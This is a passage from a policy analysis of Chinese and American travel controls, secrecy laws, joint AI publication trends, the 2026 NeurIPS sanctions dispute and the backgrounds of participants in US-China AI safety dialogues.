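The two men could still travel within China, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*, though Reuters could not immediately verify the story. On 27 April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale. Portuguese broadcaster RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* cites a later Financial Times report that other Manus managers had also been unable to leave, and that Beijing planned to lift the bans once Manus had separated from Meta. Beijing had lifted the bans on both founders by October, according to a source quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September, so his ban lasted about six months at most.

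The timing suggests that the bans helped Beijing to undo the sale. They are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat someone who attends a safety workshop, because the Manus case involved the sale of a whole company to an American owner. But both men were based abroad and had come to Beijing for a meeting, so other Chinese founders who live in Singapore or California may now hesitate to visit China, where they would meet the Chinese members of any network meant for use in a crisis.

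### The regulations of July and September 2026

State Council Order 837, a regulation on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes the part that affects staff, which restricts sending technical personnel abroad, organising people to work there, and providing guidance or training across borders. These restrictions apply only to technology that China bans from export, so they would not cover ordinary discussion of AI risks.

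The list of controlled technologies may soon grow. Of the 40 technologies in China's October 2026 draft, 23 concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, much as American rules exempt published work. It would also let companies give foreign customers online access to a restricted model. An American could therefore still test such a model from abroad, but could not see its weights or ask its engineers about confidential details.

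Order 841, the regulation on leaving and entering China, took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar citizens from leaving if they break rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on these bans. Citizens who break the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. A central department can impose this second ban, and so can a provincial government once an embassy or similar body has verified the case. If officials accused a researcher of revealing secrets at a workshop in Singapore, that researcher might miss the next several meetings abroad.

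Authorities must normally tell the person in writing why they have imposed a travel ban and how to challenge it, but not if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily cover a case about advanced AI, and the person might then discover the ban only at the airport.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whom Article 4 covers. Song and Guan say that it applies only to people who have violated a rule, and that nobody may lose the right to leave solely because of their job or employer. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, interprets the article as a clear legal basis for bans over national security risks even where nobody has broken an export rule. Asia Times (2026) likewise describes it as covering people who merely might endanger technological security. The article's text supports Song and Guan, because it requires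 both a violation and a possible danger.

The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already allows central departments to bar people from leaving China if their departure may endanger national security. Officials who cannot show a violation could use that provision instead. It would also fit the curbs Bloomberg reported better than Article 4 does, because those curbs depend on what people know rather than what they have done.

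It's too early to tell how strictly officials will apply the new rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said the rules have a "wide remit" that outsiders would understand only after seeing cases. The consultancy Trivium sees the regulation as a sign of how seriously China takes the transfer of technical knowledge, according to the Associated Press's *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

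### Secrecy, espionage and data laws

A Chinese researcher can break the law without travelling, for example by emailing a state secret to a foreign colleague. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign person or organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, but the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or the death penalty. State secrets include scientific and technological ones. The 2024 revision of the secrecy law also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could do harm if leaked.

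China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers more than classified material. It forbids obtaining or supplying documents, data and other items "related to national security and interests" for foreign organisations, but does not define that phrase. Accurately describing how a leading Chinese model failed a safety test might break the law, especially if the military uses the model. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese researcher being punished for discussing AI safety. But researchers cannot be sure in advance what the law forbids, and the penalties are severe enough that it is sensible to stay vague.

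Chinese data law requires organisations to pass a government security assessment before they export "important data", which roughly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Since 2024, data from international academic cooperation has been exempt from this assessment if it contains no important data and no personal information. Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) describes regulations that require organisations to notify the people whose personal information they send abroad. A Chinese laboratory could therefore share invented test questions much more easily than records of real users talking to its model, even though the records may reveal more about how the model misbehaves.

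Chinese companies must also consider what their employees say abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversation could transfer controlled technology. This concern closely resembles the American idea of a deemed export. They recommend written records and clear limits on information before staff travel, and a legal review before former employees join foreign research projects. A Chinese engineer may therefore arrive at a workshop with instructions about which topics to avoid.

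A 2017 law requires a foreign non-profit that wants to work in mainland China to register an office with the police or find a Chinese partner to file its temporary activities. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities mostly fall under other rules, so an American university would probably find it easier to hold a workshop in Beijing than an independent AI safety organisation would. Chinese institutions can also discourage contact by refusing to support a foreign event, as in the Chinese boycott of the NeurIPS conference.

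### Why Beijing restricts its researchers

Chinese officials worried that AI experts could reveal how far the country's technology had advanced, according to accounts of the Wall Street Journal's report. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* lists data leaks, technology theft and talent poaching as reasons for the 2025 advice. American companies recruit heavily from China. HK01 cites Carnegie Endowment figures showing that the United States gained a net 2,145 top AI researchers in 2025, while China lost a net 1,729. An engineer who has helped train a leading model may know which methods worked and which failed, and can take that knowledge along without copying a file.

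Beijing also feared that the United States might detain its AI experts and use them as leverage in negotiations. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Washington's request in December 2018, and she could not go home for almost three years. American prosecutors accused her of fraud over Huawei's business in Iran, so her case does not prove that they would arrest a visiting AI researcher without cause. But President Trump said at the time that he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal, which made Beijing's fear more reasonable.

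In public, Chinese officials describe their policy as ordinary law enforcement. When asked about Meta's purchase of Manus in April, commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the government supports companies' technological cooperation abroad if it follows Chinese laws and procedures, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Song and Guan likewise describe Order 841 as a balance between openness and security. The commerce ministry defended its draft export list partly by arguing that controls would prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and promote international governance. Keeping dangerous model weights away from attackers could serve those aims, but it is less clear how stopping engineers from discussing the dangers with foreigners would do so.

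The controls may also drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need approval. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

### Americans' willingness to visit

China can bar foreigners, as well as its own citizens, from leaving the country. CISTEC explains that the law allows this for criminal suspects and where other laws or regulations provide for it, and that this might cover foreigners who violate Chinese export controls. In principle, an American who visits a Chinese laboratory and takes home confidential details of its model could be at risk.

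Recent cases concern people outside AI research. The US government has said that China improperly detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province on 3 June 2026. China replied in August that it suspected him of breaking its laws. Chong told AFP that the case shows how many kinds of people China might stop from leaving. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended all staff travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its bankers, Chenyue Mao, from going home. Universities and AI companies might do the same, because they gain little from any one trip and would face a crisis if an employee could not return.

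The risk to an ordinary visitor is probably small. In November 2024 the State Department eased its travel warning for mainland China, but still advised Americans to be cautious because of arbitrary law enforcement and exit bans. There is no good measure of how many American AI researchers stay away for this reason. The fall in the number of Americans studying in China is poor evidence, because much of it happened while the pandemic had closed the border.

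Chinese-born Americans have more to worry about because China does not recognise dual nationality. Song and Guan warn that officials can now cross-check travel, household and passport records more easily. A scientist who became American but never cancelled a Chinese household registration may face questions on arrival. Chinese-born American scientists also had the most to fear from the China Initiative. They often speak both languages and have old classmates in Chinese laboratories, which makes them some of the most useful AI safety contacts.

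China bars some Americans from entering the country. Order 841 requires immigration officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners whom Beijing has placed on its countermeasures and "malicious entity" lists, according to China Daily's *New rules to cut overseas travel risks*. In 2023 China barred the chairwoman and the president of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, after the institute hosted Taiwan's president. Beijing is unlikely to list many AI researchers, but the rule could exclude former officials and think-tank staff, who often take part in Track 2 dialogues.

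### Whom each country's controls catch

China's newest controls reportedly apply to people who already run or build important AI systems, whereas American controls apply mainly to Chinese students and to researchers at American universities.

| | American controls | Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Graduate students with suspect affiliations, federally funded researchers, listed organisations | State employees, people with access to secrets, selected staff of AI companies |
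| Legal basis | Mostly published, though the list of institutions under Proclamation 10043 is not | Published laws, alongside unpublished approval rules |
| Warning before a trip | Often none until a visa decision | Officials notify selected people, but an exit ban may come as a surprise |
| Chance of overturning a decision | Courts sometimes rule against the government | Formal remedies exist, but authorities may withhold their reasons |

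American visa rules therefore mostly keep researchers from making new contacts, while Chinese travel controls mostly make it harder to use the contacts they already have. Li, an analyst at Singapore's Rajaratnam School, suggests in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders may keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. That may be right about the restrictions as a whole, since prominent people have more money and better connections. But it fits the approval rules poorly, because officials apply them to people who are important.

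Chinese controls could also reach a growing share of the field. According to Carnegie figures in HK01, 69% of AI researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Most of them are probably free to travel, but restricting a few well-connected people can cut many ties. In the earlier example, where ten people in a hundred have 60% of the connections, losing only those ten on the Chinese side would remove 60% of the ties, even if every American remained available. Real losses would be smaller if officials approved some trips, or if the restricted engineers knew few Americans to begin with.

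Both systems are hard to predict. A Chinese graduate often cannot find out whether Proclamation 10043 covers their university until a visa officer decides. An engineer on Beijing's approval list at least knows that they need permission, but has no published standard for judging whether they will get it. The most important difference is that American courts have ruled against the government. Judges acquitted Anming Hu and struck down the four-year limit on student visas. The Next Web describes China's informal passport rules as an exit ban without judicial review.

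Prior approval may have one advantage for AI safety contacts. If Chinese officials approve a researcher's trip to a safety dialogue, they already know about the contact, so the researcher may feel safer calling an American afterwards and may find it easier to get officials in Beijing to listen. But the American will have more reason to wonder whether the researcher is speaking freely. In an emergency, an officially approved message could still be useful, as long as the American knows it was approved.

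## Have joint AI research and shared conferences declined?

Joint work by American and Chinese scientists has become a smaller part of AI research since about 2019, but it has not collapsed. Papers from Chinese institutions now outnumber those from American ones at some of the leading AI conferences, though it is less clear how many of the authors attend. In March 2026, a dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS led China's largest scientific association to stop paying for researchers to attend the conference.

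### What counts as a joint paper

Most estimates of joint research are based on the addresses that authors give on their papers. A paper counts as US–China work if at least one author lists an American institution and at least one lists a Chinese institution, regardless of the authors' nationalities. Under the usual method, called full counting, the paper adds one to each country's total, no matter how many authors list institutions there.

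Databases also differ in what they include. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) counts only articles and reviews in Web of Science, a large index of research publications. That leaves out preprints and probably most conference papers, where much AI research appears. Its figures for China also exclude Hong Kong.

A paper can count as joint because one author lists posts in both Michigan and Beijing, even if that author worked with no one abroad. Wagner and Cai found that the share of US–China papers that had an author with addresses in more than one country fell between 2018 and 2021. They see this as direct evidence that political tension affected research. But if scientists gave up second posts after the disclosure prosecutions, part of the fall in joint papers may reflect fewer double appointments rather than fewer partnerships.

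The number of joint papers can rise when researchers move between the two countries and then publish work they began before the move. Suppose a doctoral student runs her experiments at Stanford, takes a job at Tsinghua and publishes the results with her old supervisor a year later. If she lists Tsinghua as her affiliation, the paper counts as joint, even though they did the work together at Stanford. A wave of returnees could raise the number of joint papers for a year or two while fewer new students went to America.

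Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, tried to allow for this by following individual researchers from year to year as well as counting papers. If a researcher lists institutions in both countries one year and only the American one the next, Kitajima and Okamura record a flow of knowledge only from China to the United States. Across the sciences, both methods broadly showed the two countries growing closer quickly and, more recently, moving apart.

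Chinese nationals in American laboratories distort the count of joint papers. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese report on an analysis by The Economist, about 35% of the researchers at American AI institutions are Chinese. When one of them writes a paper with an American colleague, it counts as purely American, although working together every day is probably the best way to build the relationships needed in an emergency. When the same person writes with a former classmate in Beijing, the paper counts as joint, even if every author is Chinese.

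Wagner and Cai cite earlier research showing that papers of this second kind make up a significant share of China's recorded co-authorship with other countries. They think most of the recent fall in US–China papers is probably due to fewer Chinese nationals and Chinese Americans working with people in China, but say this needs more study.

### A peak in 2019

Wagner and Cai found that US–China papers fell from 2.71% of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, a relative drop of 13%. The fall looks steeper as a share of China's own output: 12% of Chinese papers had American co-authors in 2016, and 8% did in 2021. But China was publishing more every year. If its output had grown by half over that period, the number of joint papers would have been the same in 2021 as in 2016. The joint share also fell between 2020 and 2021 in computer science, one of the fields with the most US–China work.

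They argue that politics did more than the pandemic to cause the decline, because the decline began in 2019 and China's joint work with Europe kept growing. The European comparison is the better argument. Other things being equal, a country that publishes more should take part in a larger share of the world's joint papers, as China did with Europe. Its share with the United States still fell, so the cause was probably specific to those two countries.

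The timing is less convincing because the joint share of world papers peaked in 2019, so the first lower figure is for 2020, when the pandemic had begun. But many papers published in 2020 describe earlier work. Even if Wagner and Cai are right about politics, their data cannot separate the effects of the investigations, the visa refusals and Chinese policy.

Kitajima and Okamura's paper count illustrates how much depends on the denominator. They define the distance between two countries as one minus the number of joint papers divided by the number of papers with an author in either country:

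D(X, Y) = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Suppose the United States and China each publish 100 papers, and 10 of these are joint. Together they have published 190 different papers, so the distance is 1 − 10/190, or about 0.947. If China doubles its output to 200 papers and the number of joint papers stays at 10, the total rises to 290 and the distance to about 0.966. The countries appear to have moved apart, even though they publish as many joint papers as before.

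American and Chinese researchers published 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022). That was five times the number in 2010, and far more than the 3,560 papers that Americans wrote with British colleagues, the next most common pairing. This growth may seem to contradict Wagner and Cai's result, mainly because the two comparisons start in different years. The number of joint AI papers peaked in 2019, as did the joint share of all science, and was slightly lower in 2021.

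The sources disagree more about the cause. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the index behind these figures, said it was unclear whether the dip came from a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. Joint AI papers between most other pairs of countries had also declined slightly, which suggests the cause was the pandemic or the data rather than US–China politics, at least for AI before 2022. Wagner and Cai likewise found that US–European work in computer science was losing share, although Chinese–European work gained in 2021.

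A later study makes the pandemic a less likely explanation for the whole decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications in Web of Science from 2000 to 2025 and mapped which countries published together. They divide the period into four phases:

- **2000–2009:** Western countries led a network with a single centre.
- **2010–2016:** China rose and became a second centre.
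- **2017–2021:** Collaboration reached its peak, despite growing political strain.
- **2022–2025:** The network began to split, which they call "strategic bifurcation".

The Wire China also reports that, according to the study, the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Marina Zhang, its lead author, told the magazine that the joint share had been falling in recent years, and that countries were forming one cluster around China and another around the United States. China reopened its borders in early 2023, so closed borders cannot explain why the split continued. Zhang and colleagues blame political intervention and industrial strategy. That is plausible, but co-authorship data cannot show the cause, and China's rapid growth would have lowered the joint share somewhat anyway.

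They also found that China publishes the most AI papers while the United States keeps more structural influence, roughly meaning a more central place in the co-authorship network. They recommend supporting "bridge" nations that work with both. Someone in such a country who has written papers with both sides could introduce people who would otherwise never meet. In an emergency, though, a message passed through a third person would take longer, and the recipient would have to trust one more person.

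### More joint papers but a smaller share

The American magazine WIRED counted joint US–China papers at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, and found 134 among the 4,497 accepted in 2024 and 141 among the 5,290 accepted in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the total rose by 18%, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

Even this drop may be due to chance. If every paper had the same chance of being joint in both years, a difference at least this large would still occur about a third of the time.

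NeurIPS has also more than doubled in size in five years. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. With that growth, a constant number of partnerships would soon look like a decline when measured as a share of papers.

Much of the growth in AI research has come from China. An analysis cited by The Wire China found that in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed the 5,356 papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR, another top conference, and found that mainland Chinese institutions accounted for 43.7% and American ones for 31.9%. American institutions still led among the papers chosen for talks, with about 40% against 30%. So researchers in the two countries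 increasingly publish at the same conferences without writing the papers together.

| Count | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cai, all sciences | All papers worldwide | 2.71% in 2019, 2.36% in 2021 |
| Stanford HAI, AI | Nothing; a plain number | Five times as many in 2021 as in 2010, but slightly fewer than in 2019 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AI | Joint work over time, 2000–2025 | Peak in 2019, then a falling share |
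| WIRED, NeurIPS | All accepted papers | 134 (3.0%) in 2024, 141 (2.7%) in 2025 |

These results don't contradict each other about the direction of change. The number of joint papers is far higher than in 2010, but their share is lower than in 2019. Personal impressions are gloomier than the counts. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. NeurIPS had 141 joint papers that year, but that is only about one paper in 38, so a researcher could easily know nobody who had written one.

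Some of the decline may not show in published papers yet. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. VnEconomy reports that the share of young Chinese AI researchers who stay in China to study and work rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Many joint papers come from ties formed during training, so fewer researchers moving abroad now will probably mean fewer joint papers in the 2030s, even if all restrictions are lifted immediately.

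### What the counts mean for AI safety contacts

These counts cover AI or science as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety. If, hypothetically, 2% of NeurIPS papers concerned safety and these were as likely as others to be joint, WIRED's 141 joint papers would include about three on safety. With so few papers, one research group changing its plans could look like a boom or a collapse. The researchers' names would be more informative than totals, because readers could see whether they work on advanced models and whether either government listens to them.

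In a crisis, the number of working partnerships matters more than their share of a growing field, because an American engineer who needs an explanation from a colleague in Beijing is no worse off when thousands of other Chinese researchers start publishing. By that measure, the NeurIPS figures are mildly reassuring, though the mix of partnerships can worsen while the total stays level. In a study of Chinese scientists, Aghion and colleagues found that old American partnerships continued after 2018 but fewer new ones formed. A simple count of papers does not distinguish a first collaboration from one between partners of ten years.

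Joint authorship is also only a rough guide to whether researchers know each other. Two people named on a fifty-author paper may never have spoken, and two who discuss their work at the same conference every year may know each other well without ever writing a paper together. Shared conferences might therefore matter as much as joint papers, which is one reason the trouble at NeurIPS in 2026 is important.

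### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, based in San Diego, published a handbook for that year's conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the handbook explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations.

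The handbook linked to the wrong list. US law forbids almost all dealings with organisations on the SDN list, but the link led to a Treasury search tool that also covers organisations under milder restrictions. NeurIPS did not have to enforce those milder restrictions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The tool listed major Chinese telecommunications firms and AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. Reuters reported that the policy effectively banned Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

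The Wire China understood the ban to cover these companies' collaborators. That would have affected far more people than the companies' own staff, because a university researcher with one co-author at Huawei would have had to find another conference. Huawei is a large contributor to the field and was one of four Chinese companies that together produced 447 of the papers at ICLR that spring.

Chinese scientific bodies responded within days, as HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* reports. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless NeurIPS corrected the policy. Chinese universities use that list for promotions and performance reviews, so removal could have made a NeurIPS paper much less useful to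 its author's career. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined them on Friday 27 March. It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and said it would not count papers accepted there in 2026 as achievements in its programmes. CAST accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

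Some of the anger came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although she did not work for a listed institution or hold citizenship of a sanctioned country. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

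NeurIPS backed down on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that the reversal came soon after CAST's statement, but complaints had been building all week, so CAST may not have caused it. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed the wrong link on miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond its legal obligations. This explanation is believable because the foundation had nothing to gain from excluding some of its largest contributors.

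The corrected rule is much narrower. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars organisations and people on the SDN list, along with anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. It accepts submissions from those in the milder "Non-SDN" category. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence can submit papers because the academy, though on the Entity List, is not on the SDN list. The new text wrongly describes the Treasury office that keeps the SDN list as part of the State Department.

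Even the narrow rule is a real restriction. The Wire China reports that NeurIPS described the SDN list as targeting drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but the list also includes Chinese companies such as the cybersecurity firm Integrity Technology Group. According to Tang, it includes about 873 Chinese entities. Few of them are likely to write machine-learning papers, but the affiliation clause could apply to a university researcher who also works for one.

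### After the apology

CAST did not restore its funding after the apology. On 31 March it said that money set aside for NeurIPS would go to other international conferences or to projects in China, according to *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn (聯合新聞網). Researchers could still attend if they paid for themselves or found another funder.

CAST's position on papers was milder than its first statement had suggested. It said that submitting a paper was a scholar's legitimate right, that it would not interfere, and that it attached no political or moral meaning to the choice. It would still recognise NeurIPS papers from 2025 and earlier. Researchers with 2026 papers would have to apply for recognition, and the Chinese learned society for their field would assess each paper. CAST left its policy for 2027 onwards open.

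These measures bind only CAST. It said other institutions and its member societies could decide for themselves, and most Chinese AI researchers probably get their travel money elsewhere. The computer federation had threatened removal only if NeurIPS failed to correct the policy, so the reversal may have satisfied it.

Researchers were still nervous. In April a Chinese scientist who had served NeurIPS as an area chair, a senior role in choosing papers, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another scientist was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and faced different risks. CAST had said publicly that it would not interfere with submissions, but scientists still did not want to risk their employers' disapproval. The China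 Initiative produced a similar chilling effect in America.

During the protests, some Chinese scientists also declined invitations to help oversee the review process, and it is unclear whether any changed their minds after the apology. NeurIPS relies on volunteers, and in 2025 it used 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, according to its fact sheet. It could probably replace a few dozen people without much trouble. The loss of personal contact may be greater, because organisers spend months working with colleagues abroad and tend to be senior and well connected.

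The dispute also strengthened the case in China for separate conferences. In the weeks after the reversal, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. A commentary from People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, argued on 28 March that a mature scientific power should help write the rules, not just accept them. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the 2026 organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

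That is a reasonable response to the risk of sudden exclusion, but it would also reduce AI safety contacts. If the best Chinese work moved to conferences that few Americans attended, Chinese and American researchers would lose one of the few places where they can meet without anyone arranging a dialogue.

### Earlier disputes at the IEEE

The nearest precedent is a 2019 dispute at the IEEE, a US-based engineering society that publishes many of the main computing journals. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. The society apparently feared that sending them unpublished manuscripts might break export law. Chinese scientists protested. Within days the IEEE lifted the ban, saying the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

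In both cases an American organisation applied a restriction more widely than the law required and backed down within about a week. The NeurIPS policy went further, because the IEEE had still let Huawei's staff submit papers. The IEEE was unsure what the government's rule meant and needed an official answer, whereas NeurIPS could clear up the confusion by correcting its own link. Clearer government guidance might have prevented the first dispute, but avoiding the second required a more careful reading of existing rules.

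The IEEE faced a similar question in 2004, when, according to The Transmitter, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask for permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. IEEE journals could continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. NeurIPS now says that the law strictly prohibits peer review for anyone on the SDN list. The 2004 decision concerned embargoed countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for a listed organisation, but it shows that the Treasury can be persuaded to allow ordinary scholarship. Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, said that NeurIPS should at least have told researchers whether it had asked for an exemption.

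### Who still turns up?

The main NeurIPS meeting of 2026, held in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, is too recent for attendance figures to be available. There also seems to be no public breakdown of the year's papers or registrations by country, so nobody outside the conference can yet tell whether the boycott made much difference.

The programme does not suggest a complete break. Tie-Yan Liu, the founding dean of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, was due to give one of six invited talks in Sydney. *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), says he is the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while working for a mainland Chinese university or research institute. Liu spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research, so his invitation is also an example of older ties surviving a political dispute. The organisers include people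 from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

Submissions to an earlier conference give some reason to doubt that Chinese boycotts and rankings have much effect. The China Computer Federation downgraded IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from its top category to its second some months before the 2026 meeting in Bremen, Germany. Chinese researchers still submitted over 4,000 papers, more than 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). The comparison is imperfect, because submitting to a downgraded conference carries less political risk than defying a public call for a boycott. The report also does not show how many papers they would have submitted without the downgrade.

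China had the most registrations at IJCAI, with 669 people, or 26% of the total, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than that in the halls. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed this largely to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants. The reporter's impression is not a headcount, but it is a reason not to treat papers or registrations as evidence that people have met. The refusals also show that moving a conference out of the United States does not remove the visa problem.

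NeurIPS has split its meeting across three continents, with the main site in Sydney and smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. A Chinese researcher who cannot get an American visa may still be able to attend in Sydney, provided that Australia grants a visa and nobody in China objects to the trip. An American with a limited travel budget may prefer Atlanta. The two could then publish at the same conference without meeting in person.

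## How did the people in today's AI safety contacts come to know each other?

Several of the best-known Chinese participants in AI safety dialogues studied or worked in the United States decades ago, as the crisis-network hypothesis predicts. Others trained in Britain, Japan or China, or came to the subject through diplomacy. The dialogues probably created many of the ties. It is hard to tell how much time in the United States mattered, because senior Chinese scientists have often studied or worked there, whether or not they take part in these dialogues.

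### Four overlapping circles

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists, mostly from China and the West, for meetings of two to four days that end in a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). A small organisation called the Safe AI Forum runs the series. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026.

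The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is older and deals more with war. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, founded CISS, and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, leads the American delegation.

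The third circle is the group behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it did not seem to have its own staff or budget. The paper names four people as notable in building it: Yao, Fu, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

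Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that counted the Track 2 dialogues, acts as a go-between. It convenes discussions of AI safety in China, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, had been an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

The same few people are active in several of these groups. Fu has signed IDAIS statements, helped start the Brookings dialogue and publicly announced CnAISDA, although the association's website does not mention her. Xiao Qian, the Chinese speaker alongside Brookings' R. David Edelman in Geneva in 2026, is deputy director of Fu's centre and vice dean of Xue's institute. She also sat on the Chinese side of a separate dialogue on the digital economy, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II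 Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). CnAISDA's listed address is also at Tsinghua. An American who knows five or six people at Tsinghua can therefore reach much of the Chinese side, but a single order to the university could end most of those contacts.

### How many of the Chinese signatories had lived in America?

The best list for testing the hypothesis is on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. It names 47 people who signed the statements of October 2023, March 2024 or September 2024, and gives positions for nearly all of them. Seventeen were based in mainland China. The table sorts those 17 by where they had studied or worked for a year or more. The seven it lists for the United States are a minimum, because the table relies on widely published career details and each official biography was not checked.

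| Background | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Studied or worked in the United States | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhang HongJiang, Edward Tian, Wang Zhongyuan, He Tianxing | 7 |
| Studied in another foreign country, no long American stay known | Fu Ying, Lu Chaochao and Yang Yaodong (Britain), Li Hang (Japan) | 4 |
| No long stay abroad traced | Zeng Yi, Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng, Tian Tian, Yang Chao | 6 |

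The share with experience in the United States is higher among the people who come most often. Four of the 17 signed all three statements, and three of them (Yao and the two Zhangs, but not Zeng) had spent years there.

Seven out of 17 is 41%, but that figure means little without knowing how common American experience is among comparable people who never joined a dialogue, which the list of signatories doesn't show. If 40% of equally senior Chinese AI figures had lived in America, 17 names drawn from them at random would include about seven who had, so the signatories would be typical. If the share were only 20%, a random draw would include seven or more only about one time in 26, and the count would be decent evidence that American experience makes people more likely to join.

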